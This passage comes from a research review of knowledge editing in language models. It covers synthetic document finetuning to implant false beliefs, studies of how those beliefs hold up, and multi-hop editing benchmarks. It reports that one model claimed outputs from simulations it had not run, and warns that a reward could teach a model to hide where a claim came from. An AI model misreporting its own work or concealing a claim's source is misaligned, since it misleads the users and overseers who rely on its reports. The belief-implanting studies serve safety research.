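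Reasoning before answering makes a larger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a fictional world of protein classes, all the relevant probabilities, and a series of experimental results. Models that answered immediately soon strayed far from the correct probabilities. When the newer of these models could reason first, they came close to the exact answers on problems that a formula could solve. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that some harder problems required a simulation, but it reported the output of simulations it had not run. Once it had a tool for running code, it ran the simulations and matched the Bayesian standard.

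The same study found that coherence often didn't carry over from one conversation to another. When Filbry and colleagues collected related probabilities in separate conversations, they could construct Dutch books in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they used a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. This matters for editing because a belief, as defined at the start, has to hold across questions and tasks. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also describes earlier experiments in which language models violated the martingale property, a necessary condition for Bayesian learning. This property roughly requires that a model's predictions not drift on average as it reads its own previous answers.

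None of these newer studies edited weights, so they don't show whether a weight edit would make use of a large model's ability to reason about evidence. Hase and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and later training uses a fixed set of human judgments, so neither process requires a model to revise what it has learned when the world changes. A few more training steps that make "Sunak" more likely after a certain prompt may therefore have little to do with revising a belief. The blog post *Locating and Editing Knowledge in LMs* offers a similar theory, that edits only make a particular word more likely after a particular opening. But Hase and colleagues also cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones during finetuning, which suggests some capacity for revision.

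### Problems with the standard

Hase and colleagues listed 12 open problems with model editing in their first preprint and 13 in the journal version. Several of these problems apply to the Bayesian standard itself.

New information often fits many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The backward request in the running example has the same structure. A Bayesian agent told that the prime minister's spouse is Akshata Murty doesn't need to choose a single translation. If it had considered Sunak taking office 20 times as likely as Johnson marrying Murty, and had ruled out everything else, it would now give these probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Declaring a complement is an extreme version of this, because holding all marriages constant amounts to giving every change in them a probability of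 zero.

It is hard to say where the 20 should come from. Hase and colleagues point out that rational agents with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, seeing a green apple slightly supports the claim that all ravens are black, because it leaves one fewer object that could be a raven of another color. How much it supports the claim depends on how many unseen objects the agent thinks there are. To judge whether a model's response to an edit is rational, a tester would need to know the model's background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked them.

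For drastic edits, there isn't even a list of possible worlds. Developers might want to test whether they can change a model's most basic beliefs, for example by teaching it that the moon is made of cheese. But nobody can say what else would be true if it were, including whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

Edit requests such as "The Space Needle is in London" also come without a source or supporting evidence, although a rational agent's response would depend on both. A model should accept a correction from its developers but may do better to doubt a false claim from a user. Editing tests don't separate these cases, so they don't show whether resistance to an edit is a fault.

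Keeping beliefs coherent also takes computation. An agent that tried to work out every consequence of every new fact would never do anything else, so people sensibly stop after a certain amount of thought. Hase and colleagues found no work that standardized the amount of computation when comparing editing methods, and without that standard a method can look better simply because it uses more.

A language model can express a credence in two ways. It can give the answer "Rishi Sunak" a probability of 80%, or it can write "Rishi Sunak, I am 80% sure" with a probability of 100%. An edit may change the first but not the second, and it isn't clear which one reflects what the model has learned.

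### Agents, simulators and databases

The Bayesian standard assumes that a language model has one set of beliefs and that these beliefs should be rational. Hase and colleagues consider two other possibilities. The choice among the three affects who is responsible when an edited model contradicts itself, for example by naming Murty as the prime minister's spouse but Johnson as prime minister.

If the model is an agent, the contradiction is a failure of its own reasoning, because an editor should be able to supply one fact and expect the agent to work out what follows from it. The editing method could still be at fault if it changed an answer without engaging whatever the model uses to reason.

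The model may instead simulate agents. It learned from text by many authors, and on this reading it produces what a particular kind of author would write in a given context. One answer might then reflect a writer from 2021 and the other a writer from 2023, each with consistent beliefs. The edit request is then partly at fault, because it doesn't specify whose beliefs to change. This could also explain why an edit works in one context and not in another.

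If the model is a database, the people who build and maintain it are responsible for its consistency. Hase and colleagues write that any inconsistencies "would be our own fault". But people who maintain a language model lack the integrity constraints and views that help the designers of an actual database.

Training on human feedback supports the first reading to some extent, because it rewards models for making truthful and consistent statements rather than for imitating whoever wrote the training text. We don't know how far it turns a model into an agent with its own beliefs. A failed edit could therefore result from the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its continued imitation of the training text. Tests like those above can't distinguish between these causes.

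### Whether to edit models at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue against treating language models as editable stores of facts. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, repeating the mistake would be correct by that measure. Two runs of the same prompt can also give contradictory answers. And changing which agency a model names in answer to "which government agency faked the moon landing?" would not improve the model, because it should reject the question.

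Pinter and Elhadad's title refers to the problem of scale. Wikidata had more than 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts about them change faster than anyone could edit them one by one. Choosing which facts to keep current introduces bias. They add that facts about obscure subjects are easier to change than facts about popular ones, so an edit is more likely to alter the obscure facts by accident. Testers are also less likely to check those facts.

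They also cite results showing that consistent updating can be NP-hard in truth maintenance systems, and conclude that model editing will at best approximate consistent updating. They recommend keeping facts in an external store and using weight edits mainly to study how models work. They concede that a store doesn't solve everything, since in one test GPT-3 was given current information and still often gave outdated answers from its training.

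Hase and colleagues reply that model editing is necessary because deployed models should be able to learn new facts and developers should be able to control individual beliefs. They see the difficulties as a reason to define the task more precisely, and they use their artificial world to do so.

Pinter and Elhadad's argument from scale is convincing against using weight edits to keep a model generally up to date, but much weaker against using them to correct a few important facts. Their argument from computational difficulty also applies to external stores, since updating a store requires working out what follows from each change. Later evidence supports their doubts about reliability. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested single edits under conditions closer to ordinary question answering and found a success rate of 38.5%, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports.

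## Training on documents that describe the changed world

In Hase and colleagues' artificial world, an edit changed the model's belief about which school someone had attended but not its belief about the person's likely occupation. Models normally learn about such changes from much more text. When a country gets a new prime minister, thousands of articles mention it, including many about other subjects, such as a summit or a charity that the prime minister's spouse supports. These articles describe the consequences of the change as well as the change itself. On this view, an edit becomes coherent when the model learns the edit's consequences from text, and overwriting one association is not enough.

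In synthetic document finetuning, one language model writes thousands of documents that treat a claim as true, and another trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a tool for safety research, where people may want to give a model a false belief and observe how it acts. Anthropic also uses it in alignment training, with documents that reflect the principles it has set for its Claude models. The paper's experiments test how far a new claim spreads through a model's other answers, although neither use is meant to keep facts up to date.

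### From a universe context to a finetuned model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

1. Write a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and likely implications.
2. Have a language model list types of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each type and writes them.
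3. Have the model criticize and revise each document.
4. Mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.
5. Finetune the target model to predict this text, using LoRA.

Each synthetic document starts with a fixed marker that the model gets as input but is not trained to produce. The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

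For the running example, the universe context could state that Johnson resigned in 2022, that Sunak became prime minister after Truss's seven weeks in office, and that no marriages changed. To show the model different consequences of the change, the documents might include a seating plan for a state dinner, a profile of Carrie Johnson after she left Downing Street, and a quiz about former prime ministers.

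Consistency among the documents matters more than realism. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Belief in the claim rose substantially when the documents matched the universe context more closely or stated its content more directly, while greater realism helped much less. Wang and colleagues found similar evidence by accident. They had reported that revising the drafts greatly strengthened belief, but because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts never received the universe context, and some drafts contradicted it. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

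### What the universe context decides in advance

An edit request alone leaves open what else should change, and the universe context settles some of this before training begins. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a model that is meant to believe gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The request leaves open whether a year on Earth would then change length or whether something would keep it the same.

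The claim alone isn't enough to answer this. For a planet in a circular orbit at distance r from the Sun, the length of its year is proportional to r^1.5 under the real law and to r² under the false one. The false law doesn't determine how strong gravity is at any particular distance, so a writer can choose a strength that keeps Earth's year at 365 days. But Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year would then last 27 Earth years instead of 12. Keeping Jupiter's year the same would shorten Earth's to about 160 days. The writer can't preserve both without changing physics further.

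Choosing which year to preserve is like choosing a complement for a view update. A universe context can also specify whether the old record was wrong or the world has changed. However, there is no test for whether the context specifies enough. A few paragraphs can't cover every consequence, so the model that writes the documents has to fill the gaps, and it may fill them differently in each document.

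### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. To measure it, they wrote 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
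| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and compared three methods. The first was synthetic document finetuning. The second was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The third was AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method, which they applied after splitting each universe context into single-sentence edits.

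Three tests measured whether the claim affected answers to indirectly related questions. For the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they included these tasks:

- **Downstream task:** write the code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implication:** describe the temperature safety rules for a commercial bakery.
- **Fermi estimate:** make a rough calculation of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last at a given heat.

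Slocum and colleagues used Claude to classify each answer by whether it fit the false claim or the truth better. They left out answers labeled ambiguous, so the scores don't count answers that mixed the two.

With either document training or system prompts, models applied most claims across all three kinds of question, though they did less well with egregious claims in the downstream tasks. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests, and giving it more versions of each edit didn't consistently help. This is partly because a story is hard to divide into triples. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but AlphaEdit works poorly with the longer phrases needed to identify it.

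The scores for events after the training cutoff need careful interpretation, because many of the false versions were already plausible to the unedited model. The true events were often surprising, so a version in which they never happened seemed more likely. This class also most resembles an ordinary update, such as a new prime minister.

### Variety in the documents

The best evidence that models learn from consequences written out in the documents comes from an experiment that changed only the variety of the documents. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on questions about indirect consequences.

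What a model is trained on, and how much of it, seems to matter more than how many of its weights can change. Slocum and colleagues found that a rank-one change can reliably implant a claim if the model goes through the 40,000 documents ten times. This suggests that the short rank-one edits Hase and colleagues used were not simply too small to carry consequences, although the two studies used very different models.

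It is less clear whether the models work out consequences for themselves. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked for help planning a finance degree, the finetuned model recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience. It cited a researcher, a brain-scan study and a hedge fund's 23% improvement in accuracy, all from the universe context. The model applied the claim to a new subject, but largely by repeating what it had read. The tests don't distinguish consequences that a model inferred from ones that appeared somewhere in its 40,000 documents. If most appeared in the documents, an edit covers only the consequences that the documents' writer thought to include.

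### Claims under challenge

Slocum and colleagues also tried to make the models abandon the claims. They told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had Claude argue against it over four turns. Models that were given the claim only in a system prompt often abandoned it. In the Kansas example, the prompted model correctly replied that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on documents repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

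Claims implanted with documents generally survived all three challenges, except for some egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason before answering, on six false claims and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the claims, and the model rarely switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through.

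The finetuned model used the false inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the false law in a problem but recognized the true one when it saw descriptions of both. Neither model fully believed the false law under the working definition of a belief as a claim that a model uses across questions and tasks. The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, treats this inconsistency as normal. It describes models as having "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies" and presents measurement as the main problem.

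When a questioner pointed out an established fact that contradicted the implanted claim, the finetuned models usually kept the claim. They often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding", a vague answer that avoided rejecting either the fact or the claim. This counts as robustness in the experiment, but it doesn't show that the models' beliefs are coherent. A database with an integrity constraint against holding both would reject the combination.

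Detailed evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But a search result with the false account swayed the unedited model by a similar amount for most types of claim. The models seem to rely heavily on whatever detailed text is in their context, so a model trained to believe something false could lose the belief once it searches the web. This would be less of a problem for a true update, since a search would tend to confirm it.

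The credibility of the documents had little effect on the finetuning. Replacing the people and institutions in them with more or less credible ones made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly changed belief in the others, although the models easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them directly. A Bayesian agent would have given such documents little weight. The method therefore spreads a claim widely without giving the model a reason to accept it.

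### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues tested the implanted claims with a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They trained the probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects. For most implanted claims outside the egregious class, it classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, as it should after a successful edit. But the probe gave the same result for claims placed in system prompts, and models often dropped those claims under pressure, so the result is weak evidence of a stable belief.

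In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false and 20 true claims together. They then looked for a single probe that could separate true from false across these claims and 20 others they hadn't implanted, training it on 59 claims at a time and testing it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events.

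Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that wording.

### One model for any claim in a tag

Synthetic document finetuning normally requires a new training run for each claim or set of claims. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to replace these runs with one. Sutradhar and Roger generated documents about thousands of false claims and put each document after a tag containing its claim. The model learned to predict the document from the tag. Afterwards, a user could put a new claim in the tag and talk to the model as usual.

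Their main measure was the share of answers that relied on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about claims it had never trained on, Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

| Number of claims in training | Answers that relied on the new claim |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the task easier. On 50 claims from two public datasets, including Cohen and colleagues' collection of edits, the share rose from about 16% after 100 training claims to about 60% after 4,000.

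On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the tag worked almost as well as separate finetuning for most classes of claim. In one test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The tag-trained model still held the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but models finetuned on the individual claims resisted the challenge better. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the claim without citing the tag raised the tag-trained model's figure to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward could teach a model to hide where the claim came from without strengthening its belief in the claim.

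A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, relied on the claim about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 or more claims, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It usually seemed to be following the tag as an instruction. This is a failure for safety tests that depend on the model actually holding a false belief, but it may not matter to someone who only wants current answers. For that use, the tag works much like an external memory that the model reads every time, and changing the prime minister would mean rewriting one line.

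### Real and invented things

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether training on false claims affected the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They asked whether 24 real entities and 24 invented ones were real or fictional, pairing each invented entity with a real one of the same kind. For example, they paired the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. The table shows the average probability that the models gave to "real":

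| Model | Real entities | Invented entities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Finetuned on one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Finetuning on a single false claim left the models' confidence in real things intact, but made them much more likely to accept invented entities unrelated to the claim. With famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, the difference fell only from 0.992 to 0.925, probably because those names were already familiar from earlier training. The tag-trained model was trained on far more falsehoods, but the training did less damage. That training also included true claims and ordinary instructions, and the tag may have taught the model to limit each false claim to its own context.

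An ordinary locality test would probably miss this, since its questions are mostly about real subjects. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning didn't change noticeably either. The post *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that true and false statements also became harder to separate with a linear probe on a model's internal representations. These studies trained models on falsehoods, so they don't show whether documents about a true change would have the same effect.

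Other side effects depend on how strongly the training emphasizes the claim. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a model had learned false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When a user asked what to consider in choosing a career in health policy, the model brought up the drug. The marker and the web pages reduced these irrelevant mentions but did not eliminate them.

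Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe the opposite problem. Their models could recall an implanted claim when asked about it, but often didn't use it in tasks. So they dropped the marker, and in some experiments the web pages too, to make the claim more prominent. They also report that gpt-oss-120b ended 2% to 10% of its answers in gibberish, and that some finetuned models lost general ability. Settings that make a claim affect more of a model's behavior can also make it appear where it doesn't belong.

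### The price of one changed fact

Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. At those prices, the documents for a thousand edits would cost between $16,000 and $80,000, not including training. Some edits need fewer documents. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000, and for the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set worked about as well as generating more. Egregious claims needed the most documents and gave the least reliable results.

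Plausibility is therefore a fair guide to when the method is worth using. The higher the probability the unedited model assigned to a false answer, the more fully finetuning instilled the claim, and this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The method suits a change of prime minister, which is plausible and affects many other answers. It is hard to justify thousands of documents for a correction to an obscure date of birth, because the correction has few consequences to write about.

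The work must be repeated when the facts change again. A model trained on documents about Sunak's premiership would have needed a new universe context and new documents when Keir Starmer succeeded him in July 2024. Those documents would have had to cover every consequence the model had learned from the earlier ones, including who lives in Downing Street and who sits beside the prime minister at a state dinner, because training does not record which answers depended on Sunak.

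## Do weight edits reach entailed facts? Results of multi-hop benchmarks

Training a model on thousands of documents can teach it to apply a change of prime minister to questions about state dinners, but most editing methods make only one small change to the weights. The five accounts of a coherent edit lead to different expectations about whether that is enough. In the theories of view updates and integrity constraints, systems work out derived facts from stored ones, so changing Head(UK, Johnson) to Head(UK, Sunak) should be enough. If coherence depends on recorded reasons, or on text that spells out the consequences, a weight edit should not be enough, because it supplies neither. The Bayesian standard specifies what the new answers should be but doesn't predict whether a model will reach them. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by editing one fact and asking models about others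 that depend on it.

### Chains of facts in MQuAKE

The running example comes from MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues built from chains of two to four facts in Wikidata. They used 37 common relations and the 20% of entities with the most links in Wikipedia, and dropped any chain containing a fact that GPT-J could not recall. They then used ChatGPT to write three differently worded questions for each chain.

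The benchmark has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes. One invented case starts with a chain of three facts: Andrew Stanton created the film *WALL-E*, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar is based in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of the film's creator is based in, the edited model should answer Beijing.

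Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on 3,000 of the invented cases, a subset they corrected in 2024. The table gives GPT-J's results, in percent, when they edited one case at a time. A case counts as correct if the model answers at least one of its three questions correctly.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Cases with every fact recalled | Multi-hop cases correct | Correct with step-by-step reasoning |
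|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The scoring is lenient because a question counts as correct if the model gets any of its three phrasings right. A model with a 2.5% chance of answering each phrasing correctly would score about 7% if the three chances were independent, so a model that scores 7.4% may almost never get a given phrasing right.

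Forgotten facts explain little of the failure. After ROME's edits, the model could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases. It combined the facts successfully in fewer than 9% of those cases, even if all its correct answers came from them. But the fall from 40.5% before editing probably overstates the damage, because the unedited model may have memorized some of the old answers rather than combining facts to reach them.

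For the real changes, ROME and MEMIT installed every edit, but the edited models answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop cases. The unedited model, scored against the old answers, got 34.3%. Step-by-step reasoning raised ROME to 11.3%, MEMIT to 4.8% and MEND to 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing certain relations, such as head of state. A model with edited weights can therefore answer multi-hop questions about real changes almost as well as the unedited model if it first writes down the intermediate fact.

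A right answer can also come from wrong steps. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore proposes a stricter score that requires every intermediate answer to match the correct chain. This score applies only to methods that split the question into explicit steps.

### Stale answers in the benchmark

A different team, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), audited the benchmark in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* and found that up to 33% or 76% of its questions and labels were corrupted, depending on how researchers used it. Most of the errors arise when edits from different cases conflict.

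For example, one case changes the actor Kamal Haasan's citizenship to the United States. Another case, which has no edit of its own in that run, includes a question that depends on his citizenship, and the expected answer is still based on his real one. A model that applied the edit correctly would be marked wrong on this question. Two edited cases can conflict in the same way when one changes a fact that the other relies on but does not edit.

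The table shows how many of the 3,000 invented cases had a wrong expected answer for each reason.

| Cases edited together | Edited cases affected by another case's edit | Unedited cases affected by an edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 | 2,013 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 |
| 2,000 | 619 | 910 |
| 3,000 | 998 | 0 |

The 33% figure refers to the 998 cases in the last row. *DeepEdit* (2024) had already found these cases and removed them, leaving 2,002. The 76% figure comes from the set of real changes, where editing 100 cases affects 1,421 of the 1,868. That figure applies only if researchers also score the unedited cases, which the original experiments did not.

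MQuAKE thus had the fault it was designed to detect, because each stored answer was computed from one case's edits alone. When other edits entered the same model, the stored answer went stale, like a materialized view that is not refreshed. Applying all the edits to one table of triples and rerunning every query would have prevented most of these errors. It would not have resolved direct contradictions, but the audit found only one group of those, in which one edit makes Nintendo the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang and two make it Fiat.

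Collisions can't explain the low scores in the previous table, because none occur among the invented cases when researchers edit one case at a time. Faulty questions could have lowered the scores, since in 672 of the 3,000 cases all three questions leave out part of the chain. For example, one case is meant to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three questions ask about Mohler's own religion, so an edit to the employer can't affect the answer. If a similar share of the corrected subset had this flaw and ROME failed on all of those cases, removing them would raise its score only from 7.4% to 9.5%.

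Zhong, Lu and colleagues repair the collisions by hiding any conflicting edits from the system's memory before each question. This works for an external memory but not for edited weights, where all the edits take effect together, so they made a separate set of 6,334 cases for weight edits. They also rewrote the incomplete questions.

The corrections raised scores most for the stronger methods. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, MeLLo scored 14.4% on the original invented cases and 14.6% on the corrected ones. GWalk, the audit team's own method, stores edits as triples and follows the links between them. Its score rose from 36.1% to 57.4%, so the faulty labels had hidden much of the difference between the two methods.

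The audit also suggests that some methods may have overfit the benchmark. PokeMQA has components trained on MQuAKE cases outside the usual 3,000. On the corrected set for weight edits, with every case edited, it correctly answered 30.8% of the edited cases from the training portion and 3.3% of those from the test portion. Some of this gap reflects harder test cases, since GWalk, which needs no such training, also scored lower on the test portion (44.6%) than on the training portion (62.1%).

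### Six kinds of consequence in RippleEdits

MQuAKE tests whether a model can follow a chain of facts that includes an edited one. RippleEdits, from Cohen and colleagues, covers a wider range of consequences and also checks nearby facts that should stay the same. Their example illustrates its six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
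|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling, because the relation is symmetric |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, another name for Prince, has the same new sibling |
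| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The two kinds of compositionality differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model starts from the edited fact and must then recall something about the new object. In the second, the question doesn't name the edited subject, so the model must first work out which subject it concerns.

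Cohen and colleagues collected 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata, then added 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 about popular ones. The average number of test questions per edit ranged from 19 to 27 across the three sets. They scored a method only on edits that the model could recall when asked directly, and only on test questions that it could answer before the edit, so low scores can't be due to failed edits or to facts that the model never knew.

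The weight edits averaged between 38% and 66% across the six criteria, depending on the model and the subset. The easy criteria inflate these averages. MEMIT with GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6% on the popular entities, scoring 100% on aliases and on preservation but 6.7% on logical generalization. Logical generalization was harder on popular entities for other models too. ROME with GPT-J scored 53.8% on it for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular entity has more facts that depend on the edit.

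ROME did better on larger models, across a range from a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. When it failed, the edit usually changed the old answer without making it correct. In a sample of 200 failures with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 20.5% gave the original answer, 45% were evasions such as "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong names or unrelated text. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, edits seemed to leave dependent answers unchanged, but their model was trained on a small artificial world rather than ordinary text.

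### Stating the edit in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared the weight edits with a method that changes no weights. They put the new fact before each question, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". This in-context editing did better than every weight edit they tried. Averaged over the three subsets, it beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points with GPT-NeoX and by 29 points with LLaMA.

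The table gives the scores for LLaMA in percent.

| Test | ROME | Edit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random entities, logical generalization | 54.3 | 71.1 |
| Random entities, relation specificity | 38.9 | 69.6 |
| Random entities, average of all six | 48.7 | 82.5 |
| Popular entities, logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Popular entities, relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |

The prompt did better than the weight edits both at changing what should change and at leaving the rest alone, so the weight edits weren't trading one for the other. The result also shows that they didn't fail simply because LLaMA couldn't draw these conclusions, since it drew many of them when the new fact was in the prompt.

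In-context editing was weak on logical generalization, where GPT-3, the largest model in the study, scored only 31.0% for popular entities. Cohen and colleagues read 100 of its answers to such questions and found that it had declined to answer in 49, compared with 28 for LLaMA.

The comparison also favors the prompt because the model receives exactly the right edit with every question. A system with thousands of edits would first have to find the right one, and external memories lose much of their accuracy at this step. An edit in a prompt also disappears with the conversation, so it is not a lasting belief. The prompt result is best understood as a measure of what the model can infer from an edit that it doesn't have to store or retrieve.

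### Newer editors on the same tests

Weight editing has developed since 2023, and several groups have rerun RippleEdits with current methods. The largest of these reruns is by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied 839 of the edits to popular entities, ten at a time, to Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-J and LLaMA 3 8B. Here are some of the LLaMA 3 scores in percent, where "reasoning" covers questions that combine several facts:

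| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Reasoning | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| SUIT | 98.7 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 68.5 | 58.2 |
| JNO (their method) | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with ROME's much lower 5.5% on logical generalization in 2023, because Huang and colleagues generated a set of related facts for each request and gave all the methods those facts to edit as well. A method could therefore score well by editing in the supplied consequences, without the model inferring anything. Even with that help, the best method missed more than 40% of the reasoning questions. Every method in this rerun did worse on reasoning than on logical generalization, which *ChainEdit*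 (2025) describes as the hardest part of RippleEdits.

In a separate analysis of five methods on GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that the edits also turned the model's answers from right to wrong for an average of 65% of the related facts that should have stayed the same. The edited models gave the new answer for 63% of the facts that should have changed.

The smaller reruns contain some implausible scores. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and their own method on 100 edits to popular entities. All three scored exactly zero on the second kind of compositionality, in which the question doesn't name the edited subject. Cohen and colleagues had measured 21.2% for MEMIT on it with GPT-2 XL, a much weaker model. The methods may have failed completely, but the zeros could also result from a scoring fault or from having very few usable questions.

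Perfect scores are equally suspect. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also used 100 edits to popular entities. They compared LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5 with diffusion models, which start with a blanked-out answer and fill in its words over several steps. Every preservation score was 1.00, but this is weak evidence because RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two popular edits and accepts an answer that names any one of the remaining objects. In the original RippleEdits study, MEMIT's preservation score with GPT-2 XL was 100% on two subsets and 20% on the third.

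*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses GPT-J, testing it on two-hop questions from MQuAKE, 240 with the edit in the first hop and 359 with it in the second. The paper scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the full question separately. This is better than a single multi-hop score because it shows whether the model has lost one of the facts or has both but fails to combine them.

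### Rules that only usually hold

People chose the relations in MQuAKE and wrote the rules in RippleEdits by hand, which limits how many kinds of consequence the tests can cover. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to automate this step:

1. Find the entities that an existing benchmark's questions mention, and collect facts about them from DBpedia, a public database drawn from Wikipedia.
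2. Run AMIE3, a program that looks for patterns in such facts and expresses them as rules.
3. Give a language model the relevant rules and facts, and have it write questions with answers.
4. Edit a model with ROME or another weight-editing method, and compare its answers to the direct questions with its answers to the new ones.

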